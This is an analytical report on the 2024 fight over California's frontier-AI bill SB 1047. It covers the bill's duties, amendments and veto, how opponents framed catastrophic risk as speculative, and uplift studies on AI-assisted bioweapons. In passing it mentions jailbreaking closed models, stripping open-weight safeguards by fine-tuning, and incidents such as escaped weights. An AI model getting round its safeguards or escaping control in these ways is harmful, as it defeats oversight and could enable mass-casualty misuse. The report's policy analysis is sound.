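# Arguments about evidence in the industry campaign against California's SB 1047

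## The bill, its opponents and the veto

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to take precautions against it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, writing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

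SB 1047 attracted more national attention than most state bills, partly because it would have applied to every company doing business in California. Venture capital firms, large AI companies, members of Congress and some academics campaigned against it. Much of their case concerned evidence: whether anyone had shown that AI models could cause a catastrophe, and whether tests for such dangers were good enough to write into law. They also made claims about the bill's effects on startups, researchers and people who share models freely. The text changed a good deal during the campaign, so a claim that was true in June could be false by the time the bill reached Newsom.

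### Covered models and critical harms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are usually also among the most expensive to train, so a lawmaker who wants to regulate them and exempt smaller systems can use training cost to decide which models a law covers. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and a legal cutoff based on that number is a compute threshold.

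The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning than that, the result counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to take it into account when assessing risk.

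In June 2024 no known model crossed the threshold. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it. The committee noted that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day prove capable of catastrophic harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Under the final text, the state's Government Operations Agency would therefore have revised the number of operations every year, starting no later than January 2027. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

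The bill's term for the disasters it aimed at was critical harm, and the definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or for which it gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
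- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. It also did not cover discrimination, fake images or everyday fraud.

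### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against its theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the model's risks throughout its life. The protocol had to set out the precautions, the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets, confidential information and anything dangerous to disclose. The state's Attorney General could ask for the full version.

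Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

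Reasonable care is the ordinary legal standard that requires people to take the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. In SB 1047, the legislature listed four considerations for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The standard already applied in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version of the bill that the Civil Code made people responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care.

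A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The duty therefore did not extend to copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, if those copies ran on machines outside the developer's control. The duty to assess risk was broader, because the protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with changes that other people might later make to the model, such as removing its safeguards.

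From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, meaning an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Such an event could be the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, or model behaviour that no user had asked for.

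The bill protected employees from retaliation if they reported a problem to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They needed reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was below the threshold and the employer had broken no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers working on these risks counted as employees. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

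Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching its safety duties. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill gave injured members of the public no new right to sue and left their rights under other laws unchanged. The civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. These penalties applied only where the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions and damages.

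Two other parts of the bill drew less notice. It would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, once the legislature approved funding.

### Supporters and opponents

Advocacy groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office also lists three other senators as coauthors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Geoffrey Hinton and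 Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, wrote a letter of support with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk and several former OpenAI employees also supported the bill, as LAist reported.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with large investments in AI, was perhaps the bill's most prominent critic, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit tied to one of the bill's sponsors. Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and trains early-stage startups, also opposed the bill, and Wiener addressed a single open letter to both firms. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress were on record against the bill by June.

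Among the companies that train frontier models, Meta opposed the bill as the publisher of Llama, then the best-known family of open-weight models. Google also raised objections. OpenAI argued in an August letter to Wiener that the federal government, rather than a single state, should deal with the most serious risks of AI. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and by the end of August LAist counted it among the supporters.

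The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped to set off the modern growth of AI. Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote against the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represents San Francisco. Pelosi's statement had added political significance because party watchers expected Wiener to run for her seat if she retired, according to ITPro Today's *California AI Bill Passes State Assembly, Pushing AI Fight to Newsom*.

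### Amendments, votes and veto

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly then made most of the changes that matter for the later dispute. Its privacy committee received the 5 June text, heard the bill on 18 June and rewrote much of it. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with further amendments, which the Los Angeles Times (2024) described as an effort to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley. The last amended text dates from 22 August.

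| Provision | Text of 5 June | After the privacy committee's amendments, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability or that safeguards will prevent critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses such a risk |
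| Exemption | "Limited duty exemption" for models that the developer certified as lacking hazardous capabilities | Abolished | None |
| Statements to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The Division, moved to the Government Operations Agency under a new Board of five | No Division; a Board of nine approves the agency's regulations; developers report to the Attorney General |
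| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
| Civil penalties | Suits by the Attorney General | Up to 10 percent of development cost without labour, then 30 percent | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, and only after harm or at an imminent threat to public safety |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the hands of the developer or of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Training, the covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Training, and only those models and derivatives that the developer controls |
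| Harm possible without the model | Counted only if significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Not counted if it came from information otherwise publicly accessible | Not counted if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information elsewhere |

The June amendments came partly from opponents' complaints. The Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that a developer who wanted the limited duty exemption had to decide before training whether the model would be dangerous, although a model can be tested only after it is trained. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, which put every covered model under the full set of duties. The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a company copy its own model to other hardware and treat the copy as an exempt derivative.

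The Board of Frontier Models also dates from June, when it was to supervise the Frontier Model Division, a new office that would have collected developers' certifications, accredited auditors and issued guidance. In August the legislature removed the Division from the bill but kept the Board and expanded it from five seats to nine. The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

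Anthropic had asked for several of the August changes. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the company's letter to the chair of the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic wanted the bill to drop the Division, all mention of perjury, and civil penalties for violations that had led neither to harm nor to an imminent risk to public safety. The legislature made those changes, but the final bill kept the rules on identifying customers of large computing clusters, which Anthropic had also asked it to remove.

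The 80-member Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Other counts circulated that day. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 for Bloomberg, and Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Because the Assembly had amended the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the bill on 29 August. Wiener's office reported that vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while the encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 30 to 9.

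The bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, according to *Bill Texts* (2024), a page on LegiScan, an online tracker of state legislation. He had until the end of the month to decide, and both camps spent those three weeks trying to persuade him. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, and the legislature did not override the veto.

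## What opponents meant by speculative risk

Opponents of SB 1047 called the disasters in the bill "theoretical", "hypothetical", "speculative" and "science fiction". Applied to a danger such as an AI-assisted biological attack, these words can express at least four different claims:

- No such harm has happened. Nobody has yet used an AI model to kill people on a large scale.
- No model has shown the capability. Nobody has demonstrated that an existing model can give an attacker the necessary help.
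- Nobody has shown a marginal risk, meaning a risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow.
- The harm is improbable, at least in the years for which a lawmaker has to plan.

Only the claim that the danger is improbable is about the danger itself. The other claims are about what people had seen or proved by a certain date, and all of them can be true of a danger that arrives the following year. For example, nobody had died in a jet airliner crash by 1940 because jet airliners did not exist yet.

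Opponents needed different claims depending on what they wanted. Those who rejected the bill because they saw nothing to guard against had to argue that the harm was improbable, or at least that AI models added very little to it. Those who wanted to postpone the bill had to argue only that the evidence was too thin to justify the costs and that waiting would do little harm. Those who objected to the bill's method, or to California as the regulator, needed none of the four claims.

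### Who called the risk speculative

Eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, made the argument most plainly. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they described the harms as "entirely theoretical" because there were no real-world examples of people misusing AI models to cause mass casualties. That was true as far as anyone knew, but it supports only the claim that no such harm had happened, and their argument needed the harms to be improbable. The groups also cited academic research which concluded that models like ChatGPT cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose "no existential threat to humanity". This comes closer to supporting the claim of improbability, but it concerns a different danger, since a model that cannot teach itself new skills may still have learned enough in training to help someone with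 a pathogen.

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued that the harms were improbable. His *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) said that lawmakers were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns" and called the safety worries "largely science fiction and theoretical". He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, or turn into Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. The bill covered both models that act with little human oversight and people who use a model to make a weapon, and Midha's answer on human attackers was weaker. He accepted that AI might let them work faster and on a larger scale, but said that their methods stayed the same: spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the victim), deepfakes and misinformation. Greater speed and scale is a marginal (added) risk, so he conceded part of what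 he needed to deny. He cited no test or study on either point.

Six weeks later the firm made a different argument in its formal letter to Wiener. It pointed out that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and concluded that a new law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit" (a16z, 2024). This argument is about how much the law would add, so it applies equally well if the danger is real.

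Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera and runs an AI investment fund, used the strongest language about science. Writing in TIME after the Assembly vote, he urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". After the veto, Ng (2024) complained in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that people had co-opted the term "AI safety" for "speculative risks that have little basis in science", a point he credited to Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. That phrase suggests that scientists had looked for these dangers and found little evidence of them, but Ng cited no research on weapons or cyberattacks in either piece.

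Ng's main objection, which did not depend on that claim, was that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. In an earlier newsletter, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He also wrote that nobody had worked out how to stop people from adapting a model to harmful uses. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and can get around a closed model's safeguards with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. If he is right, safeguards will not reliably hold, so the danger depends heavily on the model's capabilities, including its knowledge. This fits poorly with the view that misuse is science fiction.

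In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, warning of wider access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would be able to do in the near term. He attributed this to inexperience, "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and "wild overestimates" of their employers' lead.

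This version of the improbability claim was the most useful to opponents, because if dangerous models were many years away, the bill would have imposed costs for years and prevented nothing. But the reason LeCun gave was his opinion of the people who disagreed with him, and he offered no measurements of what models could do. His forecast deserves some weight because he helped invent the technology, though Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also helped invent it and drew the opposite conclusion. A lawmaker could not settle the question by counting eminent researchers on each side. LeCun's most dramatic statement that summer was about economics. He warned that without open-source AI, startups "will just die" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

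Opponents often used the phrase "science fiction", though not always about the risk. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the group's policy director Todd O'Boyle accused the legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies of what AI could look like". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley as saying that it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". Stanley was describing the bill, and he went on to ask for a narrower one about near-term harms.

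Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). Twelve days later, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, objecting that the bill favoured "speculative misuse over demonstratable misuse" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They gave scams and nonconsensual pornography as examples of demonstrable misuse.

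In her remark about scientific evidence, Lofgren addressed what researchers had shown and left open how likely the harm was. That roughly fits her request that the legislature set the bill aside for further study. She went further on open-weight models, writing that perhaps their risks justified the bill's precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being and to monitor them for risks. Officials can give that advice because they think the risk is small or because they cannot yet tell, so the advice alone does not show that the evidence points towards safety.

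### Opponents who accepted the subject of the bill

OpenAI did not call catastrophic risk speculative. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had national security implications and that the federal government could manage them best. In the same letter, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the bill's goal of developing and deploying frontier models safely. Kwon cited with approval Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California or withhold their models from it, but he did not repeat her remarks about evidence. His argument did not depend on any of the four claims. He wanted the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies to deal with the danger, which would have made little sense if he had thought it imaginary.

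Fei-Fei Li objected to what the bill left out. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), she wrote that it "does not address the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". She never described weapons or cyberattacks as speculative, and she said that the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". OpenAI's Kwon named bias in hiring and deepfakes as suitable subjects for state law. OpenAI therefore wanted states to handle the harms that Li criticised the bill for omitting, and it objected to the bill's coverage of weapons and cyberattacks.

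Some critics accepted the concern about weapons outright. Foundation for American Innovation's *California's push to regulate AI goes too far* said that a bill confined to capabilities useful for such weapons would be "perfectly sensible", but objected to the vague wording that decided which models an early draft covered. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed addressing the same danger through federal controls on the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs. They also argued that a state law would achieve little because people could publish a modified model in another state and Californians could download it. Both points are about which policy would work, though the first also bears somewhat on marginal risk. If materials and equipment are the main obstacle, better information from a model helps an attacker less.

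### The study that Lofgren cited

Lofgren supported her remark about "little scientific evidence" with a single reference. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had asked how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They argued that a complete answer takes six steps. An analyst should:

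1. identify the threat and the people behind it;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. examine the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 25 researchers then applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. Their example for biology was a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues on whether future open-weight models would give untrained people access to pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and his coauthors thought it identified the threat clearly. But Gopal's team had not analysed how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model, or compared the risk with what people could do using information already on the internet. In a footnote, Kapoor's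 team mentioned two experiments that had made such a comparison and found no significant advantage for people with access to a language model.

They also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software. They rated its current marginal risk as low because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The second was making sexual images of real people without their consent, where they found a considerable marginal risk. Open image models let people without expertise produce pictures of a specific person, there were already victims, and good defences seemed hard to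 find.

The paper Lofgren cited found that research was "insufficient" to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. It added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but cannot show an increased risk on its own. "Little scientific evidence" is a fair summary of this finding, but citing the paper as proof that the danger is small would be a misreading.

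The paper gave more support to Lofgren's policy advice. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to fund independent research first and to consider further intervention if it revealed significant marginal risks. They thought policies that put heavy compliance burdens on open developers needed strong justification. But they were writing about the open-weight models of early 2024, such as Llama 2, whereas SB 1047 would have applied only to much larger models, both open and closed. They excluded AI takeover scenarios, which they did call speculative, and warned that their method could not account for "unknown unknowns".

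The bill itself also reflected the idea of marginal risk, because it excluded information that was easy to find elsewhere. Opponents who were confident that AI models added nothing to what a search engine provided could therefore have expected developers' risk assessments to confirm this, although developers would still have had to pay for the assessments.

### What a lack of evidence can show

The more likely a search would have been to find evidence of a risk, the more a lack of evidence suggests that the risk is absent. People on both sides of such disputes often overlook this when they repeat that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

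Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Testers examine the model with a method that detects only 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would miss 70 of the dangerous models and correctly clear 855 of the harmless ones. If the testers find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent, or 70 out of 925.

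With a test that detects 90 percent of dangerous models, the result changes a good deal. Such a test would miss only 10 of the 100, and a null result would leave a chance of 10 in 865, or 1.2 percent. In general, if p is the initial probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Repetition can make up for a weak test. Seven null results in a row from the 30 percent test would lower the probability to about 1.3 percent if the tests were independent. They would not be independent if they all missed the danger for the same reason, for instance because they used written questions while the danger came from practical guidance at a laboratory bench.

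NetChoice and its allies cited the absence of any mass-casualty event as a reason to reject the bill. No known model was large enough to be covered in June 2024, so covered models would not have caused a disaster by then, however dangerous they might prove to be. The absence of such a disaster is therefore no reason to change an estimate of their risk, and the illustrative estimate of 10 percent stays at 10 percent. The record of smaller models is some evidence of safety, since millions of people had used them and nobody had caused a catastrophe with one. But applying that record to much larger models assumes that they will not have dangerous abilities that the smaller ones lack, which was the point in dispute.

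The gaps that Kapoor and colleagues found in the research have a similar effect. Where nobody has done an adequate study, people should stay close to their initial estimate of the risk, whether that was one in ten or one in a thousand. The bill's supporters therefore could not use thin research to show that a catastrophe was likely, and its opponents could not conclude from "little evidence" that the risk was negligible unless they already believed it.

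### Wiener's answer

Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), denying that the bill was about existential risk. Whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, he wrote, the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks" to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and the creation of new pathogens.

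The definition of critical harm supports him, because a disaster can meet it and still fall far short of human extinction. Wiener and representatives of two of the bill's sponsors also told Lovely that catastrophes of this kind were their main concern. Lofgren's reading had some basis, however. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was another sponsor, had called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and opponents often brought this up, as the Reason article did. The bill's clause on models that act with limited human oversight was also fairly close to the film scenario. Even so, "hypothetical existential risks" was a poor description of a bill whose first two categories of harm were weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure.

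Wiener was less convincing on the evidence. He called the risks "well-documented" and cited five kinds of support:

- a Bloomberg report in which an expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had gone in a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good";
- Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens;
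- OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, which named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat;
- testimony to the Senate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the same danger;
- guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommended that developers test for these capabilities.

This is good evidence that informed people were worried and expected models to improve. It refutes Midha's phrase "entirely non-existent concerns", at least if he meant that serious experts did not share them. But as Wiener presented it, none of this evidence compared what people could do with and without a model, so it did not answer the objection about marginal risk. Wiener also wrote that models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of capability in biological weapons, which implies that they had not reached it, so "tangible" was too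 strong a word. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig went further in their letter of support, calling the risks "probable and significant enough" to require testing and saying that they could emerge within years. That was also a judgement about the future, and Lovely's quotations from the letter include no data to support it.

Wiener also answered the complaint that he was neglecting present harms. He explained that Congress often combines proposals on one topic in a single package, while California's legislature usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfake pornography, deceptive election material and automated decisions that might discriminate. About 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still moving forward, and he noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all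 of the others. His list suggests that SB 1047 had not displaced work on bias and deepfakes, which weakens Lofgren's and Li's complaint.

### Hypothetical and demonstrable harms

The contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable harms was central to Lofgren's case, but it is less clear than it looks. She put misinformation among the demonstrable risks and wrote that there was "ample evidence" for it. Kapoor and colleagues, whom she cited on weapons, had found a similar gap in the evidence on misinformation. The disinformation study they examined showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but not that such propaganda changed anyone's mind or could get past social media companies' defences. They made much the same criticism of a study of spear phishing, although Lofgren and Eshoo gave scams as an example of demonstrable misuse. Of the harms that the two members of Congress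 named, only nonconsensual sexual imagery had clear support in the Kapoor paper by the standard of marginal risk. Misinformation and fraud had certainly happened, but how much open-weight models added to them was almost as uncertain as it was for weapons.

The two groups of harms also differ in how they come to light. Scams and fake images are frequent, and each case is small compared with a mass-casualty attack, so lawmakers soon have a record to learn from. With an engineered pandemic, the first recorded case would be the disaster the law was meant to prevent, so a legislature that acts only on harms that have already happened would act too late.

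Laws about frequent harms are still preferable in one respect, because their effects are easier to measure. If a state restricts deepfake pornography, it can count the cases before and after to find out whether the law works. A useless law against engineered pandemics and an effective one would look the same for many years, because in most years no such pandemic would occur under either. Lofgren and Eshoo could fairly have asked Wiener how anyone would know whether SB 1047 had made California safer.

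That difficulty is smaller for risks than for harms, and Lofgren's phrase was "demonstrable risks to public safety". An engineer can demonstrate that a bridge is at risk of collapse by finding the crack before anyone is hurt. The equivalent for AI-assisted weapons is an experiment that gives some people a model and others only the internet, then compares how far each group gets with a dangerous task. Researchers had begun to run such experiments by the time Lofgren wrote to Wiener.

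## Evidence that AI models could cause mass harm, in 2024 and since

Researchers define uplift as how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than without it. By the summer of 2024, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a controlled experiment on uplift for biological or similar weapons. None of them found a statistically significant effect, which by convention means a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. An experiment with few participants can easily miss a real effect, so a null result from a small experiment is weaker evidence than one from a large experiment. The experiments also tested smaller models than those the bill would have covered.

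### Planning an attack

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In every scenario, one team could use only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

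The teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 64 percent of the time. The judges considered none of the plans good enough for an effective attack.

An experiment with twelve plans can detect only a large effect. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published scores, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The experiment would probably have missed a true improvement of less than one point. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from the models of 2023, but a modest one remains possible. Mouton and colleagues concluded that those models could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack. They added that they had not measured how far the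 models fell short, which lawmakers would have needed to know to judge the next generation.

The models also had their safeguards on. One refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The other was more forthcoming but slow, and its users had to check its answers. Neither case reveals much about an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

The results of three extra teams, outside the main comparison, suggested that expertise mattered more than access to a model. Two of these teams had a model but knew little about biology or language models, and they received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaks, received the highest score. But its chat logs showed that it got its biology from diligent reading of scientific papers, and its assessment was easier than the others', with fewer judges and no group discussion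 of its score.

When RAND announced the study, it said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans and had not tried any of the laboratory work.

The report also contains a statistic that helps the bill's opponents more than the experiment does. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, only 36 used a biological weapon (about 0.017 percent, though the report prints 0.0001 percent, apparently a slip), and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Biological terrorism was very rare before language models existed, which supports the claim that the harm is improbable. How well this record predicts future attacks depends on why they were rare. A helpful model would change little if few terrorists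 wanted to use pathogens, but if some wanted to and lacked the skill, as Mouton and colleagues believed of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a model that supplied the skill could make the record a poor guide.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-4o added

OpenAI described a larger experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published six days after RAND's report. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists scored the answers without knowing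 who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by similar amounts. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depended on adjusting for the number of comparisons. It compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons in all, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that some will look significant by chance. A standard correction for 50 comparisons would lower the threshold for significance from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

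The result was weakly positive rather than null. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that the usual statistical rules guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. But nobody could convert 0.88 points into a real attacker's chance of success, and the company said it did not know what size of gain should cause concern. Its researchers also found that a quick internet search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. They suspected that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise held attackers back more than a lack of information, which supports the opponents' view that a model's marginal risk was small.

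Anthropic ran an even smaller trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 paper that compares published experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lists it as a three-way test with 30 experts. Anthropic tested Claude 3 both with and without its training to refuse harmful requests, and found no significant uplift.

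On 8 August 2024, the day after Lofgren wrote to Wiener about "little scientific evidence", OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI said it had randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. It rated the model's biological risk as Low and showed the results only in a chart. A commentary posted on an online forum that month, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, observed that the chart showed a clear benefit from the model, which OpenAI's text did not mention.

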